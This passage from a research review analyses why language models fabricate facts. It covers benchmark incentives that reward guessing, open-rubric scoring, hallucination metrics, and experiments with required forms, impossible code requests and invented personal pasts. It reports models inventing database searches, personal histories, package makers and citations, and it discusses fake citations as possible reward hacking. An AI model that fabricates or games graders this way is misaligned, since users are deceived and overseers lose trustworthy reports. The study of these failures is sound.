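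Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it, and trained them on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. False output rose only half as much as the share of facts that appeared once, which is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

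Miao and Kearns trained four small language models on synthetic biographies and measured how often each made errors when prompted for a particular fact, such as with a name followed by "'s birthday is", and what share of its statements were false when it generated biographies freely. Both error rates were lower when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. As training continued, errors on prompted facts kept falling, but free-form errors stayed high. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, free-form errors in one model fell by roughly 40%, while errors on prompted facts stayed about the same.

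The rates of provoked and spontaneous fabrication can diverge even though both kinds come from the same model and training data. A double dissociation between them would therefore be much weaker evidence of separate origins in a language model than in patients.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random.

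Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little. In their summary for OpenAI's website, they say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect is indirect because developers choose models and training methods by their scores, and a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains.

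Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction names a threshold *t* and asks the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

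| Threshold t | Penalty t/(1−t) | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving at the first two thresholds but not at 0.9. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

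Exams for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should tell the model the penalty. They also propose that established benchmarks adopt this rule, since a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison. The preprint calls the stated thresholds explicit confidence targets, and the *Nature* version calls the method open-rubric scoring.

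Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change a developer's choices. They gave four leading models of the time 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They compared each model's normal answers with its answers under a simple technique for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rubric, the technique reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique.

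With open rubrics, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the technique chose the better of the two answers instead. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero without the technique, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which technique looks best. Nobody in the study trained a model under open rubrics, so the results can't establish that training and selecting models that way reduces fabrication. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary tests are closer to real use, since users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

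### When a model can leave a detail out

Someone who asks a factual question can see when a model declines to answer, but the reader of a biography or a town history may never notice if the model leaves out a doubtful detail.

Kalai and colleagues deal with this only briefly. In the preprint, they mention prompts such as "Write a biography about…" and fit them into the theory by counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. They add that it would be more natural here to consider degrees of hallucination based on the number of errors. In both versions of the paper, they list omitting dubious details among the signs of uncertainty that right-or-wrong grading fails to reward, but they do not analyse omission separately.

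Counting a whole response as right or wrong works badly for long texts, because it can make them look far worse than short ones even when their claims are just as reliable. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with one claim is counted as wrong 2% of the time and a reply with 30 claims 45% of the time.

For a base model, the freedom to omit details probably makes little difference to how often it fabricates. Biographers usually include a birth date if they know it. A calibrated model will include one about as often as they do, even for people whose date it has never seen, just as it copies how often people write "I don't know".

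Omission matters more after post-training. The proof that guessing always beats abstaining assumes that abstaining earns nothing, but a reply that leaves out a date nobody asked for may still earn full marks. Whether adding a doubtful date raises the score depends on whether the grader rewards detail and whether it checks facts.

WildBench takes requests from real chats and has language models grade the replies on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, replies with factual errors or hallucinations get 5 or 6 points, the same as replies that lack key information. A model that fabricates missing information may therefore score no lower than one that leaves it out, and it scores higher if the grader misses the error.

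### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that fabrication comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and that better incentives cannot fix it. In their view, a transformer can only continue text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

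Part of this objection does not apply to Kalai and colleagues' argument. They also trace the origin of fabrication to the base model, and that part of their argument does not depend on incentives or transformers, so another architecture trained to predict text equally well would face the same bound.

The disagreement is over whether a model can learn when to abstain. "I don't know" is a continuation like any other, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern, but they deny that it can learn to produce it at the right moments. The open-rubric experiment suggests that it can, to some extent. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, and comparing two answers from the same model reduced errors without any outside source of facts. The negative scores at high penalties show that this ability is still imperfect. The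 oracle's success shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that fabrication is mathematically inevitable. It imagines a list of all possible models and defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. The paper also points to the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop.

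These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must fabricate. The halting proof allows the model to reply only yes or no, so it can't decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that would never fabricate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", though it would be of limited use. The proofs also don't show how often a model would err on the questions people ask.

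A more serious weakness is the lack of direct evidence that grading causes fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for such evidence by comparing base models with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about scientific papers, medical research and court cases. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated rate of replies with bad citations from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. In base models the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but these models seldom cited anything, so the fall does not show that they cited more accurately. Asking post-trained models for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise.

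The results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi points out that a model that had only learned to follow instructions might behave the same way. To settle this, someone would have to train the same model under different rewards and compare the results.

### What the theory predicts for the two kinds

None of these papers applies the theory to provoked and spontaneous fabrication, so the predictions here are inferences from them. If the theory is right, both kinds originate in the base model, when the training text has taught it what sort of statement to make but not the fact that belongs in it. Both should therefore be most common for rare facts. A base model should also be about as unreliable on a given rare fact whether it is asked for the fact or brings it up unasked, unless errors earlier in the same text make later ones more likely.

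After post-training, the pressures on requested and volunteered claims differ. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, which pushes a model to guess when asked a direct question. The pressure to volunteer details depends on whether graders reward detail and whether they check it. If developers changed only how question benchmarks are scored, a model might learn to abstain when asked for a birthday but still volunteer false birthdays in biographies. If they instead penalised every false claim in long texts but still graded answers to questions as right or wrong, the model might write cautious biographies but still guess when asked.

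## Question benchmarks: what they measure and what they cannot see

A question benchmark is a test of questions written in advance, each with a reference answer or a correct refusal. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used for their open-rubric experiment, is one of the best known. OpenAI released it in late 2024, when leading models had begun to answer nearly every question in older tests. It has 4,326 questions about obscure facts, each with one short answer such as a date, a name or a number. At least two people supplied a web page to support each answer. A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

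Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified* after finding that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They reduced it to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics, and correcting or dropping questions whose sources disagreed. They also dropped questions based on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies use their pages. Their set is also harder than SimpleQA by design. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred those that three models had all got wrong, and because the corrections had made the test easier, they finished by discarding questions that every leading model they tried could answer.

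*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. The researchers, who work at Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. GPT-5 also revised questions that had more than one right answer. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models answer without web search or documents. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say they do not know it, because that is better than a wrong answer.

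The grading categories are correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but mentions two possible names counts as not attempted, so the grading doesn't penalize a guess that the model labels as a guess.

### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate:

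accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get 50 right. Model A usually guesses when it is unsure, so it gives 40 wrong answers and abstains 10 times. Model B gives 10 wrong answers and abstains 40 times.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
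| Hallucination rate | 40/50 = 80% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Net score | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| F1 (used by SimpleQA) | 100/190 = 53% | 100/160 = 62.5% |

Accuracy does not show the difference between the models at all, and F1 shows only part of it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. One more guess adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction, and 2 to the top if it is right. Guessing therefore raises F1 on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60% gains on average from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right. To raise the net score on average, a guess has to be more than 50% likely to be right, since a wrong answer subtracts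 as much as a right one adds.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how often users receive false answers. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a rate of 100%. Another with 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 abstentions has a rate of only 25%, yet gives four times as many wrong answers.

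A model that never answers gets a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

### Scores in late 2026

Models improved greatly over the next year. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Google's new model, the lowest among leading models. Its accuracy was 5 points below that of an earlier Google model, possibly because it declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

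Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark on 27 October. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the new set as 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with a net score of 48. Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard but came third on net score.

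| Model | Version and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1, September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 43 | about 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1, September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 42 | about 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, autumn 2026 | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |

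(The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones by the formulas above.)

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, but Astra gives more than twice as many wrong answers and makes up for them with more right ones. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty were half a point, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, Astra would lead by about 7 points. If it were 3 points, Argon would lead by more than 20. No penalty is right for every purpose, because a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a quiz.

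The newest results are for models released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. An accuracy ranking does not show how often either model guesses.

### How the instructions change the result

Researchers often fail to separate wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

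The paper also tested how much errors depend on the way a tester asks. Two small models were given questions they had already answered wrongly, this time with different wording, instructions and settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors became correct answers in at least one version of the question, and 36% persisted in every version. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. When the instructions also told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

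One admission of uncertainty in any version of a question was enough to move it out of the persistent group, so the models may still have answered the original wording confidently. Some of the recovered answers may also have been lucky guesses, since for recoverable errors the right answer typically appeared in only 17% of rewordings for one model and 13% for the other.

Even so, the experiment shows that one sentence in the instructions can change what a question benchmark measures. AA-Omniscience's instructions invite models to abstain and say that a wrong answer is worse than none. Its hallucination rates therefore describe how models behave under instructions that most users don't give.

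### Questions with no true answer

Some tests use questions that a model should reject. A *false-premise* question contains an untrue assumption. When psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. An *invented-entity* question is about a person, place or thing that does not exist, such as Princess Lolita, whom Schnider and colleagues asked their patients about.

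Answers to questions about invented entities are easier to interpret than answers to questions with a false premise about something real. There are no facts about an invented entity, so any specific answer is a fabrication, whatever the model learned in training. A model that answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark may know the story but not have noticed the wrong name. It has also accepted the user's falsehood, which is a different fault from making one up.

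Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents about invented entities, processing 172 billion tokens in total. A program generated the documents by filling in templates from a database of made-up facts. Because the researcher knew exactly what the documents contained, a program could score the answers without human or AI graders. Most of the questions had answers in the documents. The others asked about entities that appeared nowhere in them, or about details that a particular document left out. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions on which a model failed to say that the information was missing.

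With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, and other top models had rates of 5 to 7%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, every model tested exceeded 10%.

These figures come from different groups of models, because some models cannot process such long inputs. Roig tested all 35 models at the shortest length, 26 at the middle one and 11 at the longest. GLM 4.5, which fabricated on fewer than 2% of the unanswerable questions in one comparison at 32,000 tokens, was not among the 11. The finding that every model exceeded 10% therefore doesn't apply to one of the most reliable models in the study. All the models tested are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

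Models that answered questions well did not always reject unanswerable ones. At the shortest length, two large Qwen models had almost the same overall accuracy, 90% and 89%, but one fabricated answers to 15% of the unanswerable questions and the other to 23%.

Randomness did not explain the fabrications either. Roig varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and many companies assume this is safest for factual work. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures.

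### Where volunteered falsehoods drop out

All of these tests measure only provoked fabrication. Spontaneous fabrications escape at several points between the writing of a question and the final score.

In a question benchmark, the tester chooses the subject. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model invents facts about the small town of Tarnholt, and asks who was mayor in 1921. If the model wrote freely about the town, it might never mention a mayor, but it might invent a flood. The tester has no question about a flood, and nobody can write questions in advance about every falsehood a model might volunteer.

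Testers also choose subjects that suit their tests. They want hard questions, since easy ones do not separate good models from each other, and short answers that a grader can check. In SimpleQA, a third of the answers are dates and almost a quarter are people's names. A model writing a town's history may also volunteer causes, motives and quotations, which rarely fit this format. Its volunteered claims could be more reliable than its answers if it keeps to subjects it handles accurately, or less reliable if it adds rare details to make the text vivid. A question benchmark can't show which, so a model that gets 20% of hard questions wrong may volunteer false claims at a much lower or much higher rate.

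The form of a benchmark question also makes it clear that the user wants a fact, and AA-Omniscience adds a warning about wrong answers. A request for a friendlier library notice contains nothing to prompt the model to consider whether it knows anything about the town.

AA-Omniscience also discourages volunteered claims, since its instructions ask for the answer alone. When a reply contains more, the grader still compares it with one reference answer. A chatbot that gave the right title for Kalai's dissertation but added a wrong year could therefore score full marks.

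Haas and colleagues found such extra text in many replies while checking why their automatic grader gave inconsistent marks. One question asked who governed Assam, a state in India, from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The model named the right man but added that he stayed in office until May 1950, which contradicts the dates in the question. Haas and colleagues list this as a correct answer with extra information.

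In another of their examples, a model was asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer and replied that it had been unable to find him in the major soccer databases it had access to. Developers are meant to run SimpleQA Verified without search tools, so the model probably had no databases and invented the search. Nobody had asked how it looked for the answer, and the reply would have been a complete abstention without that claim, so the claim is probably a spontaneous fabrication. The graders disagreed only about whether the reply counted as an attempt.

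Finally, question benchmarks don't count volunteered claims. Each question adds one result to the total, however much the model writes. Two models with identical benchmark scores might each write a history of Tarnholt, one making 20 claims, of which 1 is false, and the other making 60, of which 9 are false. The second history has nine times as many falsehoods because it makes three times as many claims and has three times the error rate. Measuring this difference requires counting and checking every claim, which a question benchmark does not do.

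Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A grader could check every statement in a reply, not only the requested one. Artificial Analysis already applies a similar rule to legal work. In its version of a test by the company Harvey, a document that meets every listed requirement still gets no credit if it contains a significant claim that its sources do not support. But even with stricter grading of short answers, the tester would still choose the subjects.

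The distinction between persistent and recoverable errors is hard to apply to volunteered claims. Researchers test whether an error persists by rewording the question and asking again, but a volunteered claim has no question to reword. The researcher would have to write one, and the model's answer to it would no longer be spontaneous.

### What question benchmarks do well

With a question benchmark, a tester can give every model the same task and compare each reply with one known answer. Free writing can't be compared this way, because one model may describe a town's church and another its railway. Question benchmarks are also cheap enough to run on dozens of models. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on its private questions with their scores on a smaller, published set. The correlation was 0.991, so the rankings depend very little on which set a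 tester uses.

The labels contain errors, though. Haas and colleagues corrected or removed many of SimpleQA's reference answers. The original grading instructions for AA-Omniscience treat "1.5" as wrong when the reference answer is the software version "1.5.0", even though they describe the reply as correct but incomplete, so it would add to the hallucination rate without being a fabrication. The same instructions accept a height of 1.75 metres for someone who is 1.73 metres tall. Such errors matter less for ranking models, since they affect all of them, than for estimating how often one model makes things up.

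Question scores would help predict spontaneous fabrication if models that fabricate more in answers also fabricate more in long texts. The theory gives some reason to expect this, but experiments by Miao and Kearns showed that the two error rates can change independently.

Jackson and colleagues found that, even on question benchmarks, larger models had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. They compared net scores with general ability, size and cost, but not with errors in long texts. A study that made this comparison would need models of similar ability, because errors on questions and errors in long texts may both fall simply because models improve. Even a strong correlation would only help users choose between models, not estimate how many false claims to expect in a biography.

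## Experiments that vary how strongly the input calls for an answer

Answering questions and writing long texts are different tasks, so a difference between a model's error rates on them could have many causes. Some experiments narrow these down by giving a model the same material each time and changing only the request. If models fabricated only because they lacked the facts, the wording and format of the request would have little effect on how often they did so.

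### The same question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that nobody could answer from the material. One input was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting.

Models responded in three formats. In free prose, a model wrote two to four sentences and could say that it had no evidence. In the other two formats, it filled in a form, a set of named fields like those companies use to pass a model's answers to other software. One form accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field. The other required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

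The table gives the share of trials in which each model invented a reaction. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus filled in each form 53 times.

| Model | Free prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
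| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction once in 40 prose answers, never in the form with the honest option, and every time in the form without it. The comparison between the two forms matters most, because a program scored both by the same rule, while another language model judged the prose. Removing the honest option, rather than having to fill in a form, made GPT-5.5 fabricate.

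Most of the other models don't fit *PhantomFill*'s claim that the form itself is a cause of hallucination. Eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, which left little room for required fields to raise the rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated nearly every time in all three formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 55% in prose to zero with required fields, because it refused to fill in the form and explained why. That was honest, but software that requires a completed form would treat the reply as a failure.

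The "insufficient evidence" option also did little for the open-weight models, apart from Gemma 4 26B. To check whether they merely preferred to obey the prompt, Usman ran five of them with software that allows only tokens that fit the form. Without the option, they fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials, which was almost inevitable because no permitted sentiment was honest. With the option available, all five still fabricated every time. In 200 trials they never chose it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they chose it 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was. Usman concludes that these models recognise the option and use it only where doing so has no downside for them, but 12 choices, nine of them from a single model, are weak evidence for this.

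The controls make it unlikely that the careful models were refusing everything. Some versions of the posts came with three replies that all leaned the same way, so a concrete description of the reaction was correct. The judge found no fabrication in the answers it checked for these versions.

A second set of inputs was 20 customer-support tickets for calls that had never been transcribed. GPT-5.5 had the same fabrication rates as before, 0%, 0% and 100%. The three Claude models fabricated nothing in any format, and Opus returned a short form of its own that listed the status as insufficient data. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly.

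Sonnet invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never a customer's words. Usman suggests that safety training may teach models to treat inventing one person's words as harmful, but describing a crowd as summary. The ticket form also asked for a verbatim quote, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious.

### Which fields a model invents

On the tickets without a transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 required forms, usually calling the customer frustrated. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20 and never invented a quote, writing instead that none was available.

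Usman argues that models fabricate mostly in fields where they can't hedge. For example, a model that must choose between fixed sentiments can't add a disclaimer, as it could in a text field. Usman also considers lists with a minimum number of items dangerous, but GPT-5.5 usually avoided inventing complaints to fill such a list, probably because it could write a disclaimer as a list item.

The sentiment was also easier to infer than the customer's words, which may partly explain why GPT-5.5 invented it. The ticket recorded a high priority and three earlier contacts, so a reader could reasonably guess that the customer was frustrated, but nothing in the ticket suggested what the customer had said. The form with the honest option supports Usman's explanation more directly, since GPT-5.5 stopped inventing the sentiment once it could mark the evidence as insufficient.

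For most of the models, an instruction was not an effective substitute for that option. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so if there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction had reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4 from fabricating entirely, and Opus rarely fabricated with or without it. Each model had only 10 trials, but a company that relies on such an instruction could lose its protection against fabrication by switching from prose to forms.

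All the fabrication in this experiment is provoked. The prose version includes a question about the reaction, and each form has fields for it, so the experiment compares degrees of provocation. It has no condition without a request for the reaction. To test for spontaneous fabrication, researchers could have the model shorten the post and check whether the shorter version mentions what commenters thought. GPT-5.5's low rate in prose isn't enough to predict the result, because the question itself may have prompted the model to notice that the replies were missing.

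### Requests for code that cannot exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Many named a package (a published piece of code that others can reuse) that does not exist. Others required something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. They also wrote 91 similar requests that were possible, and gave all of the requests to 17 open-weight models.

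The models produced code with no basis in real packages or mathematics for 54% of the impossible requests, and refused 31%. The remaining replies were sound in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled name. Two-thirds of the baseless replies contained complete code without any warning.

Fabrication varied more between requests than between models. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance and differences between models 15%, although the models' fabrication rates ranged from 23% to 90%. Thirty-three requests led at least 16 of the 17 models to fabricate, while ten led none to do so. The shares of variance depend on the choice of requests, and Dasu and colleagues deliberately included very different kinds. In a benchmark made up only of invented package names, differences between models would probably have explained a larger share.

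The requests that led most models to fabricate looked ordinary. Models accepted correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript packages 94% of the time, but fabricated in response to only 14% of misspelled names of real packages. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but improved less on plausible inventions, where the fabrication rate fell from 88% in the smallest models to 61% in the largest.

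The wording around a request also seemed to matter. Models fabricated in 64% of replies when the user wanted an example for internal documentation, compared with 44% when the same kind of task began as a quick question and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Rates were in between when the user mentioned a deadline or a technical manager. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the 21-point gap may come from the requests themselves, but the ranking stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. If the effect is real, a routine task that assumes the package exists may provoke more fabrication than a direct question, perhaps because it doesn't raise the issue of whether the package exists.

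In these cases the user supplies the false name, and the model invents what the package does. Some replies also invent details the user didn't ask for. Asked how to use a fictional package called @secure-io/sanitize, the model MiniMax-M3 explained how and added that the package came from Microsoft. The user had not asked who made it, and the instructions didn't need that detail, so the claim is a spontaneous fabrication inside a provoked one. It may also do more harm, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models recommend, and a developer who trusts Microsoft has less reason to check it. Dasu and colleagues gave each reply one overall label, so their results don't show how often such additions occur.

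The possible requests contain no false names, so they come closer to measuring spontaneous fabrication. Models fabricated in 5% of their replies to these requests, for example by calling functions that a real package lacks. Even these inventions are mostly provoked, because the user asked for working code and the code needs the function. Models that fabricated more on impossible requests also tended to fabricate more on possible ones (a correlation of 0.64). MiniMax-M3 seems to be an exception, with the lowest rate on impossible requests and 9% on possible ones, but the 9% probably includes unfinished replies, which the researchers usually counted as hallucinations. The model ran out of space before answering 8 of the 91 possible requests.

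A small group of requests named no package, to test whether the model would invent one. The researchers put these in a family with misspelled names, packages from the wrong programming language and altered textbook problems. The family's fabrication rate was 34% in the smallest models and 13% in the largest, far below the rates for plausible fictional names. Models seem to fabricate much more when a user gives them a plausible fictional name than when they have to invent one.

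### Why one study found no fabrication

At the opposite extreme, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found no invented facts in 5,760 answers to questions that asked for a fact missing from the source text. Five models answered these and other questions about a program-generated reference work on 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Eliav presented the same facts as plain text, prose, tables, and text with headings and bullet points, in lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

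The evidence is less varied than the number of answers makes it seem. Eliav used about 120 different questions of this kind, 20 at each of six lengths, and repeated them across models, formats and runs. Still, if even a few models were careless, they should have produced some fabrications.

Eliav points out that a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score here. Declining everything doesn't explain the results for texts of up to 64,000 tokens, because the models correctly answered at least 98% of the questions when the text did contain the fact, so they could tell whether it was there. It is a more plausible explanation for longer texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost no questions with a false premise at 2,000 tokens, but refused 90% of them at 128,000.

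*PhantomFill* also tested Haiku, which invented a crowd's reaction in 55% of its prose answers. The same model can therefore fabricate often in one experiment and never in another, even though it could decline in both.

The most likely reason is that different kinds of facts were missing. A model can infer a mood from a post's 12,400 likes and produce a plausible reaction, but it has no basis for inferring a missing entry's value from a list of fictional star systems. Eliav's reference work also described its entries in a regular pattern, which may make a gap easier to notice. The code requests differ from both cases because the models had no document to check and the request implied that the package existed.

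Eliav's and Usman's findings are compatible because Eliav varied the format of the input and Usman varied the format of the answer. Eliav's models could always reply that the information was missing, whether the input was a table or prose. The format of a document may matter little to whether a model fabricates, even if the format of the reply matters a great deal.

Roig's tests with generated documents showed that document questions do not always give such good results. The models, instructions and documents all differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

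### Is an invitation a provocation?

People often invite information without asking for it. Someone who describes caring for a sick parent may hope to hear that the listener has been through something similar. A language model has no childhood or family, so any personal past it claims is fabricated.

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, looked for such invented pasts in long conversations. In the first set, users put growing pressure on the model to be their main source of support, and it invented almost nothing about its own life. In the second set, users described a real-life experience and asked the model to respond in kind. The model invented a past in 36% of its replies, or in 39% of its turns when the reasoning text before each reply is also counted. It described pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup.

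Replacing the standing instructions with a plain instruction to act as an assistant lowered the rate from 39% to 22%, which suggests that the original instructions encouraged some of the fabrication. Chen reasonably takes the 22% rate as evidence that the model was not just playing a role. Telling the model that it had no personal past lowered the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction had no such effect. Unlike with Usman's required forms, the model could follow the instruction about its past and still give a complete reply.

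Under the rule of removing a claim and checking what remains, the invented story in these conversations is clearly provoked. The users asked for a response in kind, and a sympathetic reply without a story would not provide one. If a user had only described the experience, the same story would be spontaneous, because a sympathetic reply would be complete without it.

That second case shows where the rule departs from ordinary conversation, in which telling a personal story often invites one in return. A clinician might well say that the story had prompted the response. But if every social expectation counted as a request, hardly anything said in conversation would be spontaneous, so it seems better to keep the narrow rule and record invitations separately, as with demands for many details. An evaluator could then run each conversation twice, once with the request and once with only the user's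 story. Chen's two sets of conversations differ in too many other ways to serve as this comparison, but the near-zero rate in the first set still shows that an emotional conversation is not enough by itself to make this model invent a past.

### Provoking people and models with similar tasks

People also fabricate when they have to answer. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) collected 212 false answers by asking a non-expert questions about law, medicine, programming and other fields, without letting them look anything up. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person described correcting the way proteins fold, but CRISPR cuts DNA. Marín wanted false answers from a person to test detection software, because text from a model told to answer wrongly may carry traces of that instruction.

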